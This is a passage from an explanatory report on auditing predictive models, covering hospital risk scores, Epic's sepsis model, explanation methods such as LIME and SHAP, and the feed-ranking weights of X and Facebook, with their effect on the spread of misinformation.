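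An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma problem. Most of the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted low risk for them was right. Correcting the curve might even make the model look slightly less accurate. The records contain too few asthmatics who went without the extra care to show the correct value for asthma, so anyone who redraws the curve is relying on medical knowledge from outside the data.

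### Cost in place of need

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

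The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their diagnoses, test results and medical bills. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, although the algorithm did not use race.

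The fault arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and the health system used that as a proxy for need. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

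If the company had published its algorithm as a scorecard, a reader would probably have seen nothing strange in it, since it is reasonable to expect someone with more hospital visits and prescriptions to cost more. No single line would have been wrong the way the asthma curve was. A careful reader might have asked why a score for medical need predicted cost, but would have needed a separate measure of health to find out whom the substitution harmed and by how much.

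Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. In each case they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
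| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label moderately affected how much cost and illness the top group accounted for, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in that group. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients just below it, until the White and Black patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

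The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each level of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The researchers needed unusual access for this work, but not a more readable algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outsiders can often document a disparity, but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the objective and the prediction method. The same access would matter to an auditor of news feeds, which also rely on a proxy label, engagement.

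### A sepsis formula that hospitals could see

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a logistic regression with fixed coefficients, which is closer in form to a credit scorecard than to a neural network.

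Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of its correct alerts were for patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

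Epic objected to its model being called secret. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a company representative said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. The representative also criticised the hospital for using a low threshold and the study for ignoring the tuning that Epic requires before deployment. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

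A hospital could not have told from reading the formula how well it would work there. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The list of inputs did contain one clue. It included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital measured how much the model relied on such signs of suspicion. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan, 2024, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be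 cribbing doctors' suspicions*). A careful reader of the formula could have guessed at the problem, but only time-stamped records could show that it made the model little better than chance when doctors most needed it.

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two used different outcome data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An auditor testing a feed for false content must similarly choose between checked claims and source ratings, and that choice could change the verdict.

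### Which faults a reader can find

The three cases suggest a rough division of labour between reading a model and checking it against outcomes.

| Fault | Visible in the model? | What else people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death | Yes, in one curve | Knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics |
| Normal heart rates appear as zero | Partly, as an odd stretch of a curve | A look at the underlying records |
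| A sepsis model uses antibiotics as an input | Yes, in the list of inputs | The times of treatments and tests |
| A score for need predicts cost | Only in the choice of label | Separate measures of health |
| A sepsis model works badly at a particular hospital | No | That hospital's own outcomes |

Reading a model's formula is most useful when the test data have the same flaw as the training data, because the model then passes its accuracy test despite the flaw. Outcome data are necessary when the formula looks sensible but predicts the wrong thing, or when it stops working in a new place. A feed that spreads false posts because they attract comments would be closest to the cost case, where the formula predicted the wrong thing.

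### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that hospitals and lenders rarely have to give up much accuracy to get a model whose faults they can catch, when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or missed payments. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be readable. She also argues that a readable model helps analysts find errors in their data and then build a better model, as the heart rate curve might have done. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson go further and question whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. They complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

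Caruana and colleagues provide some support. They compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a black box of many combined trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

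The GAM with pairwise terms was the best model on one task and nearly matched the best on the other. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about this work, reports that the new model was as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best of the old neural networks. In lending, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues reported that their two-layer model of the FICO data was as accurate as neural networks.

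But the model for return visits had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine all of it, and instead showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, these included 19 hospital admissions in the past year. A doctor could use this explanation of a single prediction, but a fault like the asthma curve could still go unnoticed among thousands of other terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance so that experts see the major ones first. This helps, but a term that matters only to a small group of patients could still end up far down the list.

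In a more recent comparison of two versions of Epic's sepsis model, the black box performed better. This second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, which combine a long series of small decision trees. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

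It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the trees. Each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients, while the old one kept fixed coefficients. Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis. A fair test of readability would compare the trees with a GAM given the same inputs, label and local tuning, but Wong and colleagues did not include that comparison.

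The new version still needed local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

### Whether people notice what they can see

The asthma rule was useful because somebody read it and thought it was absurd. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing inside a model generally helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments, and the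 predictions were nearly always the same.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though most would have done better by accepting the predictions.

The experiment also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the national average.

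Two changes removed the difference. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients did worse again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

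This is a warning for anyone who plans to show a formula to a busy nurse or loan officer, or to the feed users whom Mohseni and Ragan hoped to make more suspicious. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because the participants were online workers estimating one price after another, whereas an auditor can study a model for weeks to find its faults. The researchers had looked for faults themselves. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overprice it, and they say that this would have been much harder with a black box.

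*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports a later experiment in which people had to judge which model was more accurate. They did best with the simplest explanation offered, a linear model, but the number of features made no detectable difference. Cutting a model from eight inputs to two may therefore make it easier to imitate without making its faults easier to find.

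### Explanations that hide a fault

A lender with a neural network might use LIME or SHAP to explain its decisions. LIME makes many altered copies of a single case and runs them through the network. It then fits a small linear model to the resulting scores and presents the coefficients as the explanation. SHAP also runs altered cases through the network, keeping some inputs and replacing others, and uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for the score among the inputs.

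Many of these copies don't resemble any real person. An altered loan applicant might be 19 years old and have a 30-year-old bank account. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), showed how a dishonest operator can exploit this. The operator trains a detector to tell real cases from altered ones and builds a classifier with two faces:

*e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise*

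Here *f* is a biased model, which might decide by race alone, and *ψ* is a harmless one that ignores race. Real applicants get their decisions from *f*. The explanation method mostly submits unrealistic copies of applicants, which go to *ψ*, so its explanation describes *ψ* instead of *f*.

The trick worked on data about reoffending, violent crime and German loans. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the reoffending data and got nearly identical results. Before the disguise, LIME and SHAP both correctly identified race as the most important input, but afterwards they identified irrelevant inputs instead. LIME failed abruptly once the detector was fairly accurate, while SHAP began to fail with a weaker detector, but more gradually.

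Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine these strengths by multiplying the two explanations. The combination worked for about as long as LIME did and then failed more slowly. But they tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP, and a determined operator would build one to fool the combination. They also did not test whether it explains models that aren't built to deceive as well as the original methods do.

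Other researchers have tried to make the altered copies more realistic so that they are harder to detect. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes several such methods. In one, the auditor compares explanations based on realistic and unrealistic copies, and a large difference suggests that the model treats the two kinds differently.

These defences are for an auditor who can query a model but not look inside it. An auditor who has the scorecard doesn't need them, because the card shows the whole calculation and can't contain a hidden second model. The lender could still hand over one card and use another. To rule that out, the auditor would take a sample of real applications, add up the points for each, and compare the totals with the scores the lender acted on.

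## What platforms have disclosed about their ranking rules

An outsider would need the ranking formula, the trained model behind its predictions and a record of what users saw to check a feed the way an auditor can check a lender's scorecard. X has published its formula and much of its code. Facebook's weights became public through a leak, and its parent company, Meta, now describes its feeds without giving weights.

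### The code Twitter released in 2023

Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its For You feed on 31 March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes the 2023 pipeline. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A logistic regression called the light ranker narrowed the pool. The heavy ranker, a neural network, then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to predict how likely the user was to react in various ways. The final score was a weighted sum of these predictions, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In its guide to the repository, X also lists visibility filters, which remove some posts and rank others lower for legal reasons or to protect users' trust and the company's revenue.

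Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the weights the most important part of Twitter's release. In a 2023 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he wrote that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter adjusted the weights often, so it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately. It had already updated the public file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported in the first days after the release that a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the later figure, so Twitter probably halved the weight soon after publishing it.

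The light ranker was the same kind of model as a credit scorecard, so an auditor who had its coefficients could have read it line by line. But Messing found that key parameters and model weights were missing from the release. Twitter also withheld data on how users had reacted to posts, which Narayanan accepted as necessary for their privacy. Outsiders could train the published code on simulated data, but they could not learn from this why a real user had seen a particular post.

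Twitter also withheld the code for training its detection models for most kinds of rule-breaking content, to avoid helping people evade detection. Narayanan called this a significant omission, because platforms increasingly push suspect posts down the feed without telling anyone instead of deleting them. An outsider could therefore see how the ranking rewarded posts for attracting replies, but could not work out which posts Twitter was demoting.

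Even the published parts were easy to misread. Some readers thought one rule demoted posts about Ukraine, but Messing found that it belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. Others found code that labelled posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans. According to Messing, Twitter used these labels to measure how product changes affected those accounts, which suggests that engineers worried about Musk's reach but does not show that they boosted it. The code did contain a boost for paying subscribers, which could double their scores among people who did not follow them and quadruple them among people who did. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the ranker then adjusts to those responses.

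### A ranker without named inputs

On 20 January 2026, X published the code of a different system. Its ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It predicts 15 kinds of user action, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, according to PPC Land (2026).

The heavy ranker used named inputs, so someone with the trained network could have tested, for example, how a post's score changed when its author had more followers. Phoenix instead learns from the sequence of posts that a user has liked, replied to or shared. X (2026) states in its guide to the new code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", which left few inputs with a meaning outside the model.

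Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, thinks people can learn less from X's new code than from the old code. He argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a bias no longer has to appear in the code, because the model can learn it from users' behaviour. Insults and disinformation attract reactions quickly, so a ranker trained on reactions could learn to favour them without anybody writing a rule to do so. This is a plausible way for a feed to amplify false posts, but it is an expert opinion, and Wiedemann had not tested Phoenix. He also thinks the earlier code showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas Messing saw only measurements in it.

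Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others, so an auditor with the trained model could score one false post for one user without rebuilding the whole pool of candidates. The post's position in the feed would still depend on its competitors' scores.

X did not release the trained model or the scoring weights in January. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, researchers could see that a predicted block counted against a post but not how strongly. Musk had promised an update every four weeks, but the first one in X's notes came on 15 May, about 16 weeks after the January release. It included a small, trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, and code for Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and checks them for spam and policy violations.

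### The weights of August 2026

X published its current weights on 13 August 2026, along with much more of its code than before. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights, and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* gives ten weights from 2023.

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
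| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | None listed | 5 |
| Send in a private message | None listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | None listed | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | None listed | 20 |
| Choose "not interested" | −74, for any of these three | −43.2 |
| Block the author | | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

Anyone can now do the arithmetic for an imaginary case. Suppose the model makes these predictions about one user and two posts:

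| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of copying the link | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Score with the 2023 weights** | **0.215** | **0.435** |
| **Score with the 2026 weights** | **0.230** | **0.200** |

Post B, which is more likely to start a conversation, ranks well above post A with the old weights and below it with the new ones. The negative weights can matter just as much. If the model also predicts a 1 in 5,000 chance that the user will report post A, that post's score falls by 234 × 0.0002, or about 0.047, and it drops below post B.

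After the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply the chance that a particular user will act, not the number of people who have already acted. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. Three days later, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) still made the same mistake, describing replies as worth about five points "per action".

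A post gains or loses points for what a model expects one user to do, and the user can't look up those expectations. This is easy to miss for anyone who thinks of the ranking formula as a scorecard, because a loan scorecard uses recorded facts. An applicant who loses 18 points for a missed payment can look up that payment.

The effect of the new weights on false content is harder to work out. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that, among posts about the 2024 American election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% with posts linking to high-credibility ones. If that pattern still holds, cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 lowered the scores of posts linking to high-credibility sources more. But X also added a large weight for copying links, and users may copy links to low-credibility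 posts more or less often than links to high-credibility ones. The data also come from when X used the old ranker, which influenced who saw and replied to each post.

### Adjustments after the sum

X adjusts the score after calculating the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted trace of the August code, reports about sixty predictions and a series of these adjustments. For example, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author. In the example above, this would cut post A's score from 0.230 to about 0.173 and put post B on top again. X applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

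X also reduces the scores of authors who already have posts in the ranking. The published settings work out as

*multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ*

where *k* is the number of posts by the same author that come first. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than a quarter.

Some weights depend on the relationship between the user and the author. If the two follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, and Post B would score 0.65 instead of 0.20. An auditor therefore has to know this relationship before calculating a score.

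Another rule can lift a recent post to about the 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. The rule gives newcomers a chance to find an audience, but it could also help somebody who starts a rumour from a new account, unless a filter catches the post. Finally, X rearranges the top posts so that similar ones don't appear together.

X has also begun to reward the time people spend looking at a post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula did not seem to do this, because people stare at trashy content they would never share. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts a user will spend on a post. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, but the real effect depends on how the model scales its predictions.

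An auditor can read all of these rules. But Antipov notes that some settings in the newcomer boost vary between experimental groups, so two users may get different treatment on the same day. To explain one user's feed, an auditor needs that user's settings as well as the published defaults.

### Filters for posts that break the rules

X uses a separate set of rules to determine whether to show a post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author switches off 26 of the checks, so a post may be visible to followers and missing from everyone else's recommendations. An auditor who measured the post's reach would see the combined effect of these rules and the ranking weights.

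The filters act on labels that other systems attach to posts or accounts. Antipov lists labels for spam, malicious links, sexual content, hate, violent speech, impersonation and breaches of X's civic integrity rules, among others. A civic integrity label can confine a post to its author's page. The list has no general label for false claims, though a false claim about how to vote could fall under civic integrity.

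Outsiders can more easily see what happens to a labelled post than how it got its label. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that X left out some of the rule files and the instructions it gives to Grox, and replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99. An auditor therefore can't tell from the code how many false posts the filters would catch, or how many true posts they would catch by mistake.

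### Can outsiders run the real ranker?

X appears not to have published the trained model that ranks its users' feeds, although Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker themselves "outside the company", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. According to Antipov, the release contains the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, with synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experiments. X described the trained model in the May release as a "mini" version. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide, states that Phoenix's trained parameters are not in the repository. The guide is a weak source on its own, but it fits X's descriptions, and neither X in its May notes nor Coleman in his remarks claims that the production parameters are public.

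This is a large gap for an auditor. Narayanan points out that data usually matter more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Someone who trains Phoenix on synthetic data gets a working ranker, but its predictions don't reflect how X's users respond to false posts.

Outsiders can therefore read the weighting layer, but they can neither read nor run the prediction layer beneath it. Publishing the trained parameters would let them run the prediction layer, though nobody could read millions of parameters like the lines of a scorecard. An auditor could then give the model pairs of true and false posts, along with realistic user histories, and see which posts it predicts people will share.

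### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. The company did not publish how it counted these interactions. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported the details from internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook also multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

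The documents also included Facebook's own research on the effects. X has not published such research for its weights. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards negative posts. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. An auditor could not have seen this effect in a published formula, because it came from authors adapting to the formula.

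Facebook's researchers proposed removing a term that favoured posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. The company removed the term for health and civic topics in spring 2020. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it would put less emphasis on the likelihood of comments and shares when ranking political content.

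Facebook's changes to the weight of the angry emoji are the most direct evidence that a ranking weight can affect how much false content users see. The Washington Post, citing internal documents, reported in October 2021 that Facebook had at first counted every emoji reaction as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook gradually lowered the angry emoji's weight and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and were no less active on Facebook.

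The public knows this result only through newspaper reports of internal research, and an outsider would want to see how Facebook labelled the posts and ran the comparison. Still, the case shows how a readable weight can help. Once the researchers knew that angry reactions and misinformation went together, they knew which weight to change and could then measure whether the change had worked.

But an auditor could not apply this lesson to another platform by comparing formulas. Facebook's research gives a reason to be suspicious of a high weight on reshares. On X, the low-credibility posts attracted a smaller share of replies, so a high weight on replies might reduce their reach.

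### Meta's descriptions of its feeds

Meta now publishes pages that describe its ranking systems in general terms. Its page on the Facebook feed lists some of the predictions the system makes and the signals that influence them. For example, Meta predicts whether a user will scroll past a post partly from how often that user has quickly passed the same friend's posts in the last seven days. Meta also predicts whether the user will click a link to an outside website and how long they will stay there.

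Meta does not say on the page whether each signal raises or lowers a prediction, or by how much, and it gives no weights for combining the predictions. The page covers only posts from friends, groups and pages the user has chosen, and Meta describes suggested posts separately. Meta writes that it uses "certain integrity processes" to reduce the distribution of problematic content, but it does not explain there how much they demote a post that may be false.

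An outsider could use the page to choose what to test. For instance, a researcher might make a test account scroll quickly past one friend's posts and see whether they appear less often. But an outsider can't tell from the page whether a weight favours false content, since almost any set of weights would fit the description. Nadia's letter was just as vague, but the bank's validators had the full scorecard.

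### Reasons for a viewer and reasons for an applicant

TikTok users can open a video's menu to see why it was recommended. The app lists reasons such as the user's past comments on similar videos or the video's popularity in their country. In an audit published in 2024, Sepehr Mousavi, Krishna Gummadi and Savvas Zannettou tested these explanations with automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done. Many of the explanations were generic, and some were wrong. For example, TikTok cited past comments as a reason for recommending videos to accounts that had never commented.

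A lender who gave such a reason would break Regulation B. A false reason on TikTok is also easy to miss, because few people will check the explanation for a video they have already watched. Even a true reason, such as popularity in the user's country, could explain little, since it would apply equally to thousands of videos the user did not see.

X's new tool, Under the Hood, is for authors instead of viewers. X first offered it to a random group of accounts. Users can download a summary of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts over the past month. In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes a statement from X that it wants people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". An author who finds a label can at least suspect a mistake. But the summary gives totals for the month, while Nadia's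 letter was about one decision. It also leaves out the ordinary predictions, which can keep a post low in the ranking without any label.

X could give users reasons closer to a lender's. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.10 for the chance that the user would copy its link, 0.05 each for a like and a reply, and 0.03 for a repost. X could tell the user that the main reason was the predicted chance of copying the link. This would accurately describe the weighting layer, and an auditor who had the predictions could verify it by simple addition, but it wouldn't explain the prediction itself.

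### Whether publication helps

Messing was sceptical of the 2023 release partly because Twitter had just raised the price of its data service, to about $500,000 a year for the access that outside researchers needed. This made it much harder to study what the published code did. He thought people could learn little from the code without the model's inputs, parameters and data, and that even with them, researchers would probably still need to audit the system's behaviour.

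Narayanan was more positive about the formula than about the code. Rankers of this kind follow a well-known template, so outsiders learn little from most of the code. The choice of signals and weights is more informative, and a platform can publish it without releasing any code. Users can also learn from the large negative weights that selecting "not interested" can improve their feed. He accepted that people might use the formula to game the ranking, but argued that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

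The releases have also let outsiders catch errors, including some they had made themselves. Messing could correct the rumour about Ukraine because the code was public, and X's note about the 468 likes persuaded some readers because they could follow the calculation. Researchers could rebuild X's scoring method and simulate how other formulas would affect low-credibility posts. Because X has published two sets of weights, anyone can see that it now gives replies less weight than before and gives copied links a lot of weight.

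None of this proves that X runs the code it publishes. X described the January code as representative of its internal model apart from some optimisations for scale. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish the company's entire code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). To check this properly, the reviewers would need the stored predictions for a sample of real feeds. They could then apply the published weights and adjustments and compare the result with what each user saw. If fact-checkers also labelled the posts in the sample, the reviewers could find out which predictions made false posts rank higher.

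## How ranking many objectives at once differs from scoring one outcome

Even if the outside reviewers Musk promised found that X's live feed matches its published weights exactly, there is a strong case that they would have learned less than a bank's validator learns from a credit scorecard. That case starts with the weighted sum they would have checked, *S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*.

Nadia's scorecard combines several facts to estimate one outcome, while the feed's formula combines estimates of several outcomes, one for each kind of reaction. The platform constantly recalculates these estimates for people who respond to what it shows them. Lenders and hospitals face milder forms of some of the resulting problems, so the comparison with scorecards fails more badly for some problems than for others.

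### No term for truth

X's formula does not include a prediction of whether a post is accurate, and a more readable model would not add one. If an engineer replaced the neural network behind the reply prediction with a GAM, its curves would show an auditor which features raise the predicted chance of a reply, but not whether those features are more common in false posts.

Engagement is a proxy label, as cost was for medical need in the hospital algorithm. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may reply to a post because it angers them, click on it to find out more, or watch it out of temptation. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter in which users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking picked for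 them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that ranking by measurable engagement can deprive users of much of what they would have valued, and that mixing some riskier items in with the popular ones recovers much of it. But even a perfect measure of value to the user would not measure truth, because people can value a false story, on reflection, if nobody has told them it is false.

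A lender scores applicants to predict an outcome it doesn't yet know, but every finished loan is eventually recorded as repaid or defaulted. Few posts ever get a comparable label.

X's Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and rate each other's, produces marks of this kind. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, count 1.18 million notes on about 714,000 posts from 2021 to 2024, a tiny fraction of all posts. The notes also come late. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), X takes 15 hours on average to publish a note, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours before somebody writes a note and another six to seven before the raters reach a verdict. Raters found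 only 10.1% of the health notes helpful, and many never got a verdict.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) finds that the first comment disputing a misleading post arrives after a median of six minutes, whereas the first Community Note takes 9.7 hours. However, 79% of posts that never got a note also attracted such a comment within two hours, so a single comment does little to distinguish posts that get notes from posts that don't. The number of these comments is more informative. By the time a first note would typically appear, posts whose notes X later displayed had a median of 15.5, compared with 4 for posts without notes. But people have to see a post before they can dispute it, so no comments exist when the feed first ranks it.

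Bayiz and colleagues add the missing term. If *v* is a post's existing score and *c* its credibility, they sort posts by

*v + αc*

where *α* sets how much credibility counts. They define *c* as the chance that a randomly chosen person would not rate the post as misinformation, and they estimate it by pooling people's ratings with a verdict from a language model that has read related news. For example, suppose the language model finds a new post credible, and its verdict counts as ten votes, eight for the post and two against. Then *c* starts at 0.80. Later a note calls the post misleading, and 30 raters find the note helpful while 10 do not. The post now has 18 votes out of 50, and *c* falls to 0.36. While the post is reaching most of its audience, its credibility score depends almost entirely on the language model.

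An auditor could read *α* but not the language model's reasons. X already has labels with this problem. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that Grok can label posts as spam or low quality, but that the release defines neither label.

Still, the weighted sum can include a term for whether a post is true, and Meta says it already uses predictions of whether a post is problematic. In this respect, ranking feeds differs from scoring loans only in degree. Platforms have far fewer verdicts on truth to learn from, and they get them after most of the damage has been done.

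### Weights with no right answer

Once a ranking formula includes a term for credibility, someone has to decide how much weight it gets relative to replies and likes. The standard way to describe that choice is Pareto optimality. A ranking is Pareto optimal if no other available ranking does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto-optimal rankings form a trade-off frontier. A platform whose ranking is off the frontier could improve at least one objective, such as credibility, without doing worse on the others. Once the ranking is on the frontier, the platform can only show more credible posts by giving up some replies or likes.

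Any ranking that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights lies on the frontier. If another ranking did better on one objective and no worse on the rest, its sum would be higher, so the first would not be the maximum. Each set of weights therefore gives a point on the frontier, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one point to another.

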